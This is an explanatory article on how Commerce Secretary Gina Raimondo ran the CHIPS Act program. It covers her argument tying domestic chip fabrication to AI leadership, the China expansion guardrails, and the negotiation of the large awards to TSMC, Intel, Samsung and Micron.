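# Gina Raimondo and the CHIPS Act: paying for AI chip production in the United States

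## The CHIPS Act and Raimondo's case for it, 2022 to early 2024

Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist and governor of Rhode Island, was US Secretary of Commerce from 2021 to January 2025. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, gave her department $39 billion to attract chip factories to the United States. Its supporters worried about chip shortages at car plants, weapons that depended on foreign parts, and China. ChatGPT was released less than four months after the signing. By early 2024 Raimondo was telling audiences that the United States could not lead in artificial intelligence without leading in making the chips it runs on.

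### Making an AI chip, and where the work happened in 2022

An AI processor starts as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD use specialized software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. American companies led in chip design in 2022. They also led in design software and several kinds of factory equipment, according to the Center for Global Development's *Shock Proofing Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

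Most of the design companies own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips under contract. In the foundry's chip factory, or fab, machines build the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into separate chips and test them. The result is a logic chip, which performs computations. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023) noted in *Frequently Asked Questions*, their guide to the law for Congress, that only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung made the most advanced logic chips.

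The processor also needs memory chips to hold the data it works on, and these are made in separate fabs using different processes. The United States once led in memory too. Price competition drove most American companies out of the business in the 1980s and 1990s, and by 2022 even those that remained did most of their manufacturing in East Asia. This account comes from *Vision for Success* (2023), in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the program's goals. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and houses the CHIPS Program Office, which managed the $39 billion.

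Packaging is the last step in production. In ordinary packaging, a factory encloses a finished chip and adds the connections to the device around it. Advanced packaging joins several logic and memory chips, sometimes stacked, into one working unit, and AI processors depend on it. NIST cited estimates that the United States had only about 3 percent of the world's capacity for packaging of all kinds.

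The American share of world fabrication capacity for all types of chips fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Raimondo put the later share at 12 percent. Sargent and colleagues gave several reasons for the decline: foreign governments subsidized fabs, fabs cost less to run abroad, American firms outsourced manufacturing to foundries, and chipmakers preferred to be near East Asia's electronics factories.

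The dependence was almost total for the most advanced chips. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade group, put 92 percent of world capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the remaining 8 percent in South Korea. SIA used these figures to argue for federal incentives.

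### What Congress gave her to spend

Congress had created the incentive program in January 2021 but had not funded it. The 2022 act supplied $52.7 billion. The Commerce Department received $50 billion of that, with $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research, including a national technology center and a program on advanced packaging. The Defense Department, the State Department and the National Science Foundation shared the other $2.7 billion.

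The department could use the $39 billion for direct funding, which companies do not repay, and for loans and loan guarantees. A given sum could support much more lending than direct funding, because borrowers repay most of what they owe. Sargent and colleagues explain that up to $6 billion of the fund could cover the government's cost on as much as $75 billion of lending. The department expected direct funding to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's cost, and its total support to stay below 35 percent of capital spending.

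A separate investment tax credit paid back 25 percent of what a company spent on a qualifying factory. (Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025.) The Internal Revenue Service ran the credit, and a company that met the conditions could claim it without negotiating with Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost $24.5 billion through 2027, nearly two-thirds the size of the fund Raimondo controlled.

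She had wide discretion within that fund. At least $2 billion had to go to mature chips, the older types that cars, medical devices and many weapons use. No single project could receive more than $3 billion unless the President certified to Congress that it needed more. Recipients had to accept limits, known as guardrails, on what they could build in China and three other countries. Otherwise, the statute, as published by FindLaw, leaves the Secretary to "determine the appropriate amount and funding type" of each award. NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the notice inviting applications, told companies that "there is no one-size-fits-all award."

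The Commerce Department itself made the biggest decision about the money. In a September 2022 strategy, it planned to put about $28 billion into leading-edge logic and memory chips and about $10 billion into everything else. It made this plan before ChatGPT was released, so the AI boom did not cause the split, though it later gave Raimondo a new argument for it.

### From the space race to AI

Raimondo made her first full case for the program at Georgetown University in February 2023, a week before applications opened. In the prepared text, *The CHIPS Act and a Long-term Vision for America's Technological Leadership*, she compared the task to President Kennedy's call to put a man on the moon. By 2030, she said, the country would have at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, several high-volume advanced packaging plants, and memory fabs that could compete on cost. She wanted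 $50 billion of public money to draw in at least $500 billion from private investors. She said people should judge her on whether the program built a reliable industry that protected American technological leadership, and whether it looked after taxpayers' money.

NIST defined a cluster as a compact area with several commercial-scale fabs, nearby suppliers, research facilities, and a large skilled workforce. Each cluster had to be big enough that chipmakers would keep expanding there after the subsidies ended. NIST wanted two clusters because it thought relying on one was too risky.

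Most of the harm that Raimondo described at Georgetown had already happened, and much of it involved cheap chips. She said Ford lacked parts for things as simple as windshield wipers, and workers at some of its plants had worked a full week only three times in 2022. Manufacturers of pacemakers and insulin pumps had also run short. When she discussed defense, she mentioned hypersonic weapons, drones and satellites. She named AI once, in a list of future technologies, between materials science and "applications we haven't even thought of yet."

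A year later AI was at the center. On February 26, 2024 she spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In her prepared text, *Investing in Leading-Edge Technology*, she observed that generative AI had not even been part of the vocabulary when Congress debated the law. The moon landing was still there, and so were the two tests. But she now had a specific customer for the fabs, and her argument had tightened into a chain:

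1. Training a single frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of leading-edge chips.
2. The United States neither makes nor packages any of those chips.
3. A few places in Asia make nearly all of them.
4. America's position in AI, and the defense systems that will use AI, therefore rest on a supply that events abroad could cut off.

In her delivered remarks, Raimondo said, "You can't lead in AI if you don't lead in making leading-edge chips," according to CSIS's transcript, *Secretary Raimondo* (2024). That line was stronger than anything in her prepared text, where she said only that the program had to succeed if the country wanted to continue to lead.

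The prepared version is easier to defend. Moments after the line about leading in AI, Raimondo conceded that the United States already led in both designing chips and developing large language models. It had done so while making none of the chips in question. Domestic fabs may have other benefits, but the country had not needed them to lead in AI up to 2024.

The claim might still hold over a longer period. NIST argued that a country without fabs loses the practical knowledge that leads to better manufacturing processes and, in time, to better designs. Raimondo had made the same point at Georgetown, saying that American engineers in the 1960s found small improvements every day that come only from producing millions of wafers. The argument is plausible for manufacturing, where American companies did fall behind. It is much less convincing for design, because American firms came to dominate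 AI chips during the same three decades in which the country's share of fabrication shrank.

The claim about a cut-off would stand even if the American lead in design were secure, because a design is useless when nobody can manufacture it. Sargent and colleagues identified real risks to supply in China's military spending, its threats to take Taiwan by force, typhoons and water shortages. A customer that lost its foundry could not simply take the same design to another one. NIST quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that switching manufacturers typically adds a year or more, since engineers have to alter the design to suit the new factory's process. Building a fab on a new site typically takes two to four years.

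If the supply of chips from Taiwan were cut off, AI companies could keep using the chips they already had but would be unable to add computing power. The cut-off would also hit developers in other countries who buy from the same fabs. American companies could therefore lose most of their supply of new chips and still be ahead of their rivals. Raimondo identified a danger to the chip supply, but she weakened her case by presenting it as a question of who leads.

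Her defense argument has a similar gap. She asked the CSIS audience to think of models that would be used for military equipment, nuclear simulation and satellites, and asked whether they wanted to buy "all those chips from Asia." The armed forces did lack a domestic source of leading-edge chips, according to NIST, but they also rely heavily on mature chips, for which the law guaranteed only $2 billion. Raimondo promised to spend several times that.

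### The 20 percent target

At CSIS, Raimondo gave the goal as a market share for the first time, having described it at Georgetown as a number of clusters. She expected the program's investments to set the country on course to make about 20 percent of all leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero. She said she could now give a figure because her staff had seen the companies' applications, but she did not show how they had calculated it.

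Both ends of that range depend on the definition of leading-edge. For logic chips, NIST used the term for fabs that produce at high volume with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine circuits with very short-wavelength light. Sargent and colleagues set the cut-off at 5 nm or smaller, and the American share was zero under either definition.

The US share is less certain to be zero if the cut-off is loosened to all chips below 10 nm. The Hoover Institution counted Intel, an American company with fabs in the United States, alongside TSMC and Samsung as able to make these chips at commercial scale. The consulting firm BCG described the US share in 2022 as "nearly zero." Raimondo's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan matches the SIA's number for chips below 10 nm, so she was in effect using a stricter definition for America's share than for Taiwan's. The United States is about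 as dependent under either definition, but measuring progress requires using the same one throughout.

A later forecast, SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), projected that the United States would have 28 percent of world capacity for advanced logic by 2032. That figure is higher than Raimondo's target, but the two are not directly comparable. The forecast covers all logic chips below 10 nm, runs two years longer, and measures capacity, while her target was for actual production.

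The meaning of "leading-edge" could also change by 2030, because NIST defined the term by what it "currently" included and chipmakers introduce a new generation every few years. A fab making 5 nm chips in 2030 might count toward the 20 percent if the cut-off stays fixed, but not if it moves. Raimondo did not say in her prepared text which kind of cut-off she meant.

The 20 percent target covers only logic chips. Raimondo called leading-edge memory "a critical input for AI systems" and said she wanted the whole supply chain in the United States, from raw silicon to advanced packaging, but she set no percentage for memory or packaging. The country could therefore meet the target and still have to send its AI chips to Asia for packaging, the final step. NIST had warned a year earlier that more fabrication without more packaging would limit the gain in resilience.

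Even if everything went to plan, making 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips would give the United States some protection against a supply disruption but not independence. Raimondo pointed out that the biggest buyers of these chips are American: Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A fifth of world output would probably not meet their demand if Taiwan's fabs stopped. She had said at Georgetown that the country was "not aiming for self-sufficiency," and in the prepared CSIS text she promised only that supply would "no longer be as vulnerable."

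Ben Schwartz, the program's former director for national security, made the case for a modest share in a mid-2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*. He argued that even a small leading-edge capacity is valuable because it gives the country something to build on, and going from zero to one is much harder than going from one to two or three.

### Why grants, when there was already a tax credit?

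At CSIS, Raimondo responded to the complaint that the government had no business picking winners and losers. She agreed that choosing companies was risky, but said there was "way more risk in doing nothing" because the country could not rely so heavily on one part of the world for the century's most important piece of hardware.

Raimondo's argument answers people who would leave the industry alone, because it compares her grants with no subsidy at all. It does not answer a more careful objection that Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, raised with Schwartz. Schneider agreed that the dependence on Asia was unsafe and that the government should act, but the law already contained a simpler subsidy, a large tax credit. If Congress had stopped there, officials would not have had to choose among companies, negotiate a contract with each, or attach what he called a "heap of riders making demands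 on companies." He also asked whether the companies, whose executives followed the news about Taiwan too, would have invested anyway.

Schwartz gave two main answers. First, a single fab can cost as much as $30 billion, so $39 billion would not go far unless officials bargained hard, and he believed that uncertainty about the size of the awards had led companies to commit more of their own money. Second, he said, a tax credit makes American production cheaper, but the security risk came from having so much production in one place, not from high cost. Once a flat credit runs out, companies return to wherever production is most efficient, whereas a contract can hold them to commitments about where they build and who supplies them.

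The evidence on the first answer is mixed. Companies had announced about $200 billion of American chip investment before the department made its large leading-edge awards, which is equally consistent with Schwartz's account and with companies wanting only the tax credit. Raimondo told the CSIS audience that the credits would prove an "unbelievably powerful" part of the package and were the reason she could do so much with limited grant money. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal funding as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. This is good evidence that they responded to the prospect of public money, but weaker evidence that they needed grants on top of a credit. BCG expected the United States to attract 28 percent of the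 world's chip investment in the decade to 2032, against 9 percent at the pace before the act, but that comparison also does not separate the effects of the grants and the credit.

Schwartz's second answer is better. With grants, Raimondo could favor leading-edge fabs, insist on clusters, and turn down projects that did little for security, while a tax credit goes to any factory that qualifies. But if contracts were the reason to prefer grants, the grants had to meet a higher standard, because their value depended on what the contracts made companies do, including what they agreed not to build in China.

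## The rules against expanding in China, 2023

The 2022 law barred recipients from spending CHIPS money on chip factories outside the United States. That ban could not do much by itself, because an award frees up a company's own money to spend elsewhere. Suppose a company has set aside $10 billion of its own for a fab in Texas and then receives a $2 billion award for it. The company must spend the award in Texas, but it now has $2 billion of its own money free for a plant in China. American taxpayers have in effect helped to pay for the Chinese plant.

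Congress therefore restricted what the whole company could do in China, not only how it spent the grant. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) described the aim as keeping federal money from "effectively subsidizing" advanced production there. Congress put a similar limit on companies that claimed the investment tax credit. This slightly weakens Schwartz's case for grants, since Congress could ban expansion in China without a negotiated contract.

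### What Congress wrote and what Commerce decided

*Semiconductor incentives*, in the U.S. Code, bars a recipient for ten years from any "significant transaction" involving the "material expansion" of chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It makes exceptions for older, or "legacy," chips, and a recipient that breaks the rule must repay the whole award. But Congress did not define a material expansion. It set the cut-off for legacy logic chips at 28 nm and left the cut-offs for memory and packaging to the Secretary. It also exempted her decisions on expansion from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

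Raimondo's department published a proposed rule for comment in March 2023 and received 27 submissions. On September 19 she promised a House committee that no money would go "out the door until the guardrails are finalized," according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023). The final rule, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), followed six days later, and a correction came in December.

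| Question | The 2022 law | Proposed rule, March | Final rule, September, with the December correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a material expansion? | No definition | Over 5% more capacity at a facility, from added space or equipment | Over 5% more capacity from an added cleanroom, production line or other space; from December, also any new facility |
| What is a significant transaction? | Each company's agreement defines it | $100,000 in total over the agreement | Each company's agreement defines it |
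| When does an existing legacy plant lose its exemption? | No limit given | After adding a line, or growing by 10% or more | After growing by 10% or more through new space or lines |
| When does a plant "predominately" serve the local market? | No definition | At 85% of output by value | At 85% of output by value |
| Which affiliates does the expansion limit cover? | Generally those with 80% common ownership | Those with 50% | Generally those with 80% |

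### The expansion clawback

The ban applies to the award recipient and every member of its affiliated group, so a recipient cannot avoid it by having a subsidiary build the plant. It lasts ten years from the date of the award and covers fabs, packaging plants and plants that produce blank wafers.

The company and the department first record the capacity of each existing plant in China in their agreement. For a fab, capacity is the number of wafers started per year. An expansion is material if added cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space raise capacity more than 5 percent above the recorded figure over the ten years. A cleanroom is the dust-free area where a fab processes wafers. Small additions count together toward the 5 percent.

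The exceptions are for legacy chips. Logic chips count as legacy if they are of the 28 nm generation or older. DRAM, a computer's working memory, qualifies if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuits are spaced, is above 18 nm. NAND flash, which stores data, qualifies if it has fewer than 128 layers. Packaging qualifies if it does not use advanced three-dimensional stacking. An existing legacy plant can add space as long as its capacity grows by less than 10 percent.

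A company can expand a legacy plant by more than 10 percent, or build a new one, if at least 85 percent of the plant's output by value ends up in finished products, such as phones or cars, that people use in China or another listed country. It doesn't matter where the chipmaker first ships the chips. Some older chips, including those for quantum computing and those hardened against radiation, get no exception because the department considers them critical to national security.

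Before any significant transaction that may involve a material expansion, the company must notify the Secretary, even if it believes an exception applies. The Secretary has 90 days to give an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for information. The company then has 14 days to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Once a refusal is final, the company has 45 days to certify that it has dropped the plan. A company that goes ahead must repay the full award. The Secretary can waive repayment if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk.

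As a hypothetical example of the 5 percent limit, a plant in China makes advanced memory and starts 100,000 wafers a month, so its agreement records a capacity of 1.2 million a year. Five percent of that is 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month.

- The company extends the cleanroom and adds 4,000 wafers a month. This is 4 percent, so it is within the limit.
- Three years later it adds a line for another 2,000. The two additions come to 6 percent, and the company has put its whole award at risk.
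- Suppose it had instead replaced old machines with faster ones in the existing cleanroom and raised output by 8,000 wafers a month. Under the rule's definition this is not a material expansion, because the company added no space or line.
- It could also switch to a newer process that fits 50 percent more memory on each wafer. The plant would then produce half as much memory again with no change in its official capacity.

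If the same plant made legacy chips, it could add space for fewer than 10,000 wafers a month. It is unclear whether the plant could add space for exactly 10,000. The rule removes the exemption at "10 percent or more," but NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the guardrails, updated in October 2025, says that companies may grow by 10 percent. It also says that the rule prevails in any conflict.

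In its commentary on the final rule, NIST described upgrades as permissible if they did not increase overall capacity, but the definition does not include that condition. A cautious company would use its agreement to settle whether the condition applies.

### The missing new factories

The September definition left out new fabs. It described a material expansion as an increase in the capacity "of an existing facility" above the figure in the company's agreement, and a new fab has no earlier capacity to exceed. Read literally, the rule stopped the owner of the hypothetical plant from adding 6 percent to its capacity but let the same company build a second plant next door.

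The March proposal had referred to "a facility," which could be old or new. In a correction, also titled *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), NIST called the omission inadvertent and added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing" to the definition. The correction took effect on December 28, 2023. New legacy plants could still qualify for the 85 percent exception.

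A company would have been rash to rely on the September wording, because the law restricts expanding manufacturing capacity in China and does not distinguish between new and existing buildings. Still, for three months the rule's main definition did not cover the most obvious way to expand.

### The technology clawback

Because limits on construction do not stop a company from sharing what it knows, the technology clawback bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with, or licensing technology to, a foreign entity of concern. The term covers companies based in China or organized under Chinese law, companies elsewhere in which the Chinese government holds at least 25 percent, and companies on several American sanctions lists. The ban applies only to technology that raises national security concerns, which the department defined by listing certain chips and citing parts of the export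 control list. It lasts for the term of the award, which may be longer or shorter than ten years.

If the recipient itself breaks this rule, the law requires the Secretary to recover the whole award, with no option to negotiate. Congress had not extended this clawback to affiliates, and NIST worried that a parent company could have a subsidiary collect the award while the parent did the research. It therefore decided to add conditions to the agreements that cover any company under common control with the recipient. The Secretary can accept a lesser remedy if one of those companies breaches them. Commerce could add these penalties only by contract, and it chose to keep them flexible, even though the parent's research might do as much damage as the subsidiary's.

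NIST exempted work on technical standards, research within a corporate group, the exchanges needed to have chips packaged, and patent licensing, since patents are already public. Joint projects already under way could continue if the company listed them in its agreement.

### What the chipmakers asked for

South Korean companies had the most at stake. Samsung's complex in Xi'an made about 40 percent of its NAND flash, and SK hynix made about 40 percent of its DRAM in China, according to The Korea Daily's *U.S. Chips Act offers some comfort to Korean chip makers*. In a public filing, the South Korean government objected to any "unreasonable burden on companies investing in the United States." *South Korea asks US to review China rule for chip subsidies* quoted the filing and cited a Yonhap report that the government wanted the 5 percent limit raised to 10 percent. The government also wanted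 the United States to clarify what the technology clawback covered, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Urges U.S. Government to Allow Up to 10% Semiconductor Production*. KED Global reported that two industry associations, SEMI and SIA, had also sought a 10 percent limit.

The department refused to raise the number, but it accepted another request, to measure expansion by physical space. SIA had argued that newer machines usually process more wafers than the ones they replace, so routine replacement could push a plant over a limit based on output. It also argued that new cleanrooms are easier for officials to spot. NIST agreed on both points.

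This concession was probably worth more to Samsung and SK hynix than the doubled limit they did not get. Doubling the limit would have allowed the hypothetical plant another 5,000 wafers a month, whereas the new test sets no fixed cap on upgrades inside the existing cleanroom. Baek (2023), in *Samsung, SK relieved by revised chip restrictions on China*, found Korean officials and experts satisfied that the worst case had passed.

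The department also dropped the $100,000 threshold for a significant transaction. Commenters had called it far too low when a single fab can cost billions, and it would have covered almost any equipment purchase. NIST noted that the law left the definition to each agreement and that different companies might need different figures. The change made the rule more workable, but it also moved an important number out of the public text and into the individual agreements.

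The four companies that later received the largest awards all had operations in China, and the rule let them keep running every plant. Samsung could upgrade its Xi'an plant within the existing space, but it could not use the legacy exception there for NAND with 128 layers or more. TSMC had fabs in Shanghai and Nanjing. Its 28 nm production counted as legacy, but its 16 nm production in Nanjing did not, because 16 nm chips use a newer transistor design. Intel packaged and tested chips in Chengdu, and Micron did so in Xi'an. The rule left both companies room to expand conventional packaging, but much less room to expand the advanced packaging that AI processors need.

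### Too loose or too strict?

One argument that the rule was too loose is that it allowed upgrades. A South Korean ministry, quoted by The Korea Daily, pointed out that denser chips mean more chips per wafer, "which translates into a capacity expansion." A plant could therefore become much more productive while its official capacity stayed the same. One commenter warned NIST that China could easily set up small research companies that American officials would struggle to track. NIST relied mainly on recipients to check their partners. Another commenter expected recipients to rush into new projects so that they could claim they had started before the rule. NIST responded by protecting only projects named in the agreements.

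Critics on the other side thought ten years was a long time to hold a plant near its present size. CSIS's *"Guardrails" on CHIPS Act Funding to Restrict Investments in China* warned of burdens on companies with large Chinese operations, supply disruptions and higher prices. Companies also objected to the 85 percent test, because chips pass through distributors and device makers, so the manufacturer often does not know where they end up. NIST accepted that companies might have to build new tracking systems but kept the test.

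The complaint about tracking is fair. The larger claim, that the limits would make the subsidies unattractive, looks weak because all four companies later accepted awards. The objection about upgrades is stronger, though how strong depends on the rule's purpose. Raimondo wanted chip production to be less concentrated in Asia, and banning new advanced plants in China serves that aim. The ban does much less to stop existing plants there from becoming more advanced, so the government had to rely on export controls for that.

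### Export controls and enforcement

The guardrails apply only to companies that have signed a CHIPS agreement. Export controls, which restrict who can send certain machines, chips and know-how to China, apply whether or not a company has taken a subsidy. A chipmaker with no award could plan a new fab in China without breaching the guardrails, though it might still need an export license for the equipment.

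For companies that did sign, the guardrails can restrict more than the export rules do. NIST deliberately made the technology clawback broader, partly because recipients have operations abroad that the export rules may not cover. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) advised companies that they would have to comply with both sets of rules.

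The expansion clawback remained in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*. NIST had expected to enforce it rarely. It estimated that the rule would affect fewer than ten firms and reasoned that a new fab takes years to equip and would be hard to hide from the trade press. The Secretary must tell Congress within 60 days of finding a violation, but most of the records that companies submit are confidential under the U.S. Code. The rule might therefore stop an expansion without leaving a public trace, if a company gave notice of a plan, was refused and dropped it.

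## Negotiating the awards to TSMC, Intel, Samsung and Micron, 2023 to January 2025

Congress gave Raimondo $39 billion in August 2022, before the office that would spend it existed. Its first employee, Mike Schmidt, started as director in September. He had worked in government for years but warned Raimondo that he lacked some of the background the job seemed to need. As he recalled in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), she told him that getting something done in government "is its own craft" and that they would build a team with the other skills.

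On his first day she introduced him to Todd Fisher, who had worked at the private-equity firm KKR and became the office's chief investment officer. Fisher wanted a staff that could negotiate on equal terms with the chipmakers' bankers and lawyers. The office hired from Goldman Sachs, Blackstone, the chip industry and the civil service, and it gave each large applicant its own small deal team. It had about 180 people at its peak. Congress had made hiring easier by letting the office pay up to 25 employees more than senior civil servants earn. The office also had $780 million for running costs, according to Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, an interview with Schmidt, Fisher and their chief of staff, Sara Myers. Raimondo met candidates herself to persuade them to join.

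### How a deal was made

The office published its main goals and opened applications in February 2023. It received more than 600 statements of interest and, in the end, 103 applications. A large award went through these stages:

1. The company submitted an application with a detailed financial model of its project.
2. Officials judged it on six criteria. Economic and national security counted most. The others were commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans and broader benefits such as research. An applicant had to reach a minimum on each, but the office gave no scores.
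3. The two sides signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, a non-binding outline of the sum and the milestones.
4. The office completed its checks on the company's finances, customers, construction plans and security risks.
5. The two sides negotiated a binding contract.
6. The company paid for the work itself and claimed its award in portions as it reached each milestone.

*Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counted 161 milestones across the funded projects, covering construction, equipment installation and minimum production levels. Commerce could demand money back from a company that missed certain milestones.

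Schmidt and Fisher sent preliminary offers around Thanksgiving 2023. Intel took until March to agree to terms, and TSMC and Samsung signed in April. The officials hoped that lawyers would settle the rest, but the companies disliked the draft contracts. They wanted to know when the government could stop paying and who would be running the office in ten years. Schmidt spent a week going through the details at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan, where one of his lawyers had to explain a law on flying with American airlines. TSMC's lawyer said that Japan had no such contract and had paid after the company sent in evidence of its investment.

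Fisher said that in June 2024 nobody on the team expected to get all the deals done. The office concentrated on TSMC, reasoning that other companies would accept terms the industry's most important firm had signed. Every Monday morning, Raimondo went through the deals one by one and asked which chief executives she should call.

### How much to pay

Commerce had promised to pay only the "minimum amount necessary to incentivize investment," as NIST's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* put it. The office estimated the return a company would earn on an American fab, counting the tax credit and any state or local help. It then worked out how much more the company needed to reach its hurdle rate, the lowest return at which it would invest.

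Suppose a company would spend $20 billion on a fab in Arizona but expects to be $7 billion better off building it in Taiwan. The 25 percent tax credit is worth $5 billion if all the spending qualifies. An award of $2 billion, or 10 percent of the cost, would close the remaining gap, so a $4 billion award would spend an extra $2 billion on the same fab.

A company knows its own costs and prospects far better than the government does, and it gains by making its project look unprofitable. The office therefore generally required profit sharing for awards above $150 million. If a project earned much more than the company had forecast, the company would owe the government part of the excess, typically around 22 percent. This condition made the investment less attractive, but Fisher defended it as a way to get companies to report their numbers honestly. It probably discouraged only the worst exaggerations,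 because the thresholds for sharing were so far above the forecasts that Commerce did not generally expect to collect anything.

Leading-edge companies had asked for more than $70 billion, about two and a half times what the department had set aside for them. Raimondo told their chief executives that they would be "lucky to get half," according to CSIS's transcript of her February 2024 speech. When they came back to finalize the deal and learned they would get less than half, they told her they didn't feel lucky. She also turned away, for the time being, good projects that wouldn't start operating until after 2030.

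The four largest awards came to about $25 billion, roughly a third of what the leading-edge companies had requested. This gap is weak evidence of a good bargain, since a company that expects to get less than it requests can start by asking for too much. Judging the bargain requires knowing whether the companies would have built the same fabs for less, which outsiders cannot check without the financial models.

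### The four awards

| Company | Direct funding, as signed | Planned US investment | Award as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans | Over $65 billion | 10%, not counting loans |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Nearly $90 billion by 2030 | 9% |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Over $37 billion | 13% |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | About $125 billion over two decades | 5% |

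Micron's share looks low partly because its plan covers a much longer period than the others.

TSMC agreed to preliminary terms in April 2024 and signed its final contract in November. The award supports three fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, which NIST expected to make tens of millions of leading-edge logic chips at full capacity. TSMC also committed to bring A16, its most advanced process, to the United States. This award had the clearest link to AI of the four, because TSMC already manufactured the graphics processors used for machine learning and the central processors in data-center servers.

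The office mainly wanted a third fab from TSMC. Fisher said that, because of the way TSMC builds its sites, a third fab makes a fourth almost certain, and a company with four will go on to six to get the full benefits of scale. The office therefore saw no reason to pay for a fourth. Dan Kim, the program's chief economist, said in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that Taiwanese suppliers had told him to come back when there was a third fab. Until then it made more sense for them to export from Taiwan. TSMC did later announce more fabs, but demand for AI chips had grown so much by then that the announcements are weak evidence for Fisher's theory.

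The first Phoenix fab is harder to reconcile with the pricing rule. TSMC had started building it before the CHIPS Act passed, yet $2.9 billion of the package went to it. Schmidt said the office funded fabs already under construction to gain leverage over what came next. TSMC had announced its second fab in December 2022, well before it had an award, so the third fab is the government's clearest gain from the award.

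Intel received the largest award. Raimondo announced preliminary terms of up to $8.5 billion in March 2024, and the final contract in November was for $7.865 billion. Sanders, Malik and colleagues report in *Factbox-US finalizes more than $6.1 billion funding for Micron under CHIPS Act* that Commerce reduced the sum after Intel won a separate $3 billion Pentagon award. That contract, called Secure Enclave, was to make leading-edge chips for the government. It also used CHIPS Act money, so Intel's total was about $10.9 billion, more than the original offer. Raimondo said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Intel Announcement* that Intel would make leading-edge chips, including chips for AI, in Arizona and Ohio, package them in New Mexico, and develop new technology in Oregon.

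Samsung's award shrank the most, from $6.4 billion in April 2024 to $4.745 billion in December. Commerce said Samsung had scaled back its investment plans, according to a Reuters report carried by CHIPS for America. The company still planned two leading-edge logic fabs and a research fab in Taylor, Texas, and an expansion of its older plant in Austin. Raimondo described the chips as essential to AI. She also said the United States was now the only country with all five leading-edge manufacturers, the fifth being SK hynix. NIST named no AI customer for the Taylor fabs in its announcement.

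Micron's award was for memory, which AI processors need in large amounts. In December 2024 the company received up to $6.165 billion toward fabs in Clay, New York, and Boise, Idaho, where it planned to make its most advanced memory chips. It hoped to invest about $100 billion in New York and $25 billion in Idaho over two decades, according to NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success*. Micron also had a preliminary agreement for $275 million to modernize a plant in Virginia, which would make older memory chips for cars and industrial equipment. That agreement had not been made final when Raimondo left office.

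### The push for packaging

Officials had to seek out packaging projects. Fisher said that bringing advanced packaging to the United States "wasn't on the table for the first year or so," and he doubted that the packaging company Amkor would have come if the office had struck quick deals with TSMC and Intel.

Amkor received up to $407 million in December 2024 for a $2 billion plant in Peoria, Arizona, near TSMC's fabs. Commerce expected the plant to handle about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million packaged units a month. The award covered about 20 percent of the cost, more than the usual 5 to 15 percent.

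SK hynix received up to $458 million and a $500 million loan for a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. The plant will package high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The company planned to start mass production there in the second half of 2028. The memory chips in the stacks will have to be made elsewhere.

The two awards filled an obvious gap but together came to less than 3 percent of the program's direct funding. Intel's work in New Mexico also added some packaging capacity.

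### Was it too slow?

Commerce signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023, 16 months after the law passed, and announced its first final award in September 2024. Some companies postponed their plans while they waited. In December 2023 Samsung put off full production at Taylor from 2024 to 2025, and trade publications suggested that the wait for federal money had contributed. The next month TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year and gave uncertainty about the funding as one reason, according to the Congressional Research Service.

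The officials replied that they had started from nothing and that the companies were slow too. Intel did not submit its last application until September 2023. Fisher added that a private-equity firm might close five or six large deals in a year, with its lawyers and standard contracts already in place. But Schmidt conceded that choosing a formal application process had slowed the work. He also said he would advise any future team to drop 25 to 50 percent of the protective clauses the office had negotiated and accept the extra risk.

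The Diplomat's *The US CHIPS Act 2 Years Later* (2024) argued that the verdict on the law depends on which of its objectives one has in mind. The awards came too late to relieve the shortages Raimondo had described at Georgetown, which GAO dates from 2020 to 2023. A year's delay matters less if the aim is to build an industry over decades, though it left less time to meet her 2030 deadline.

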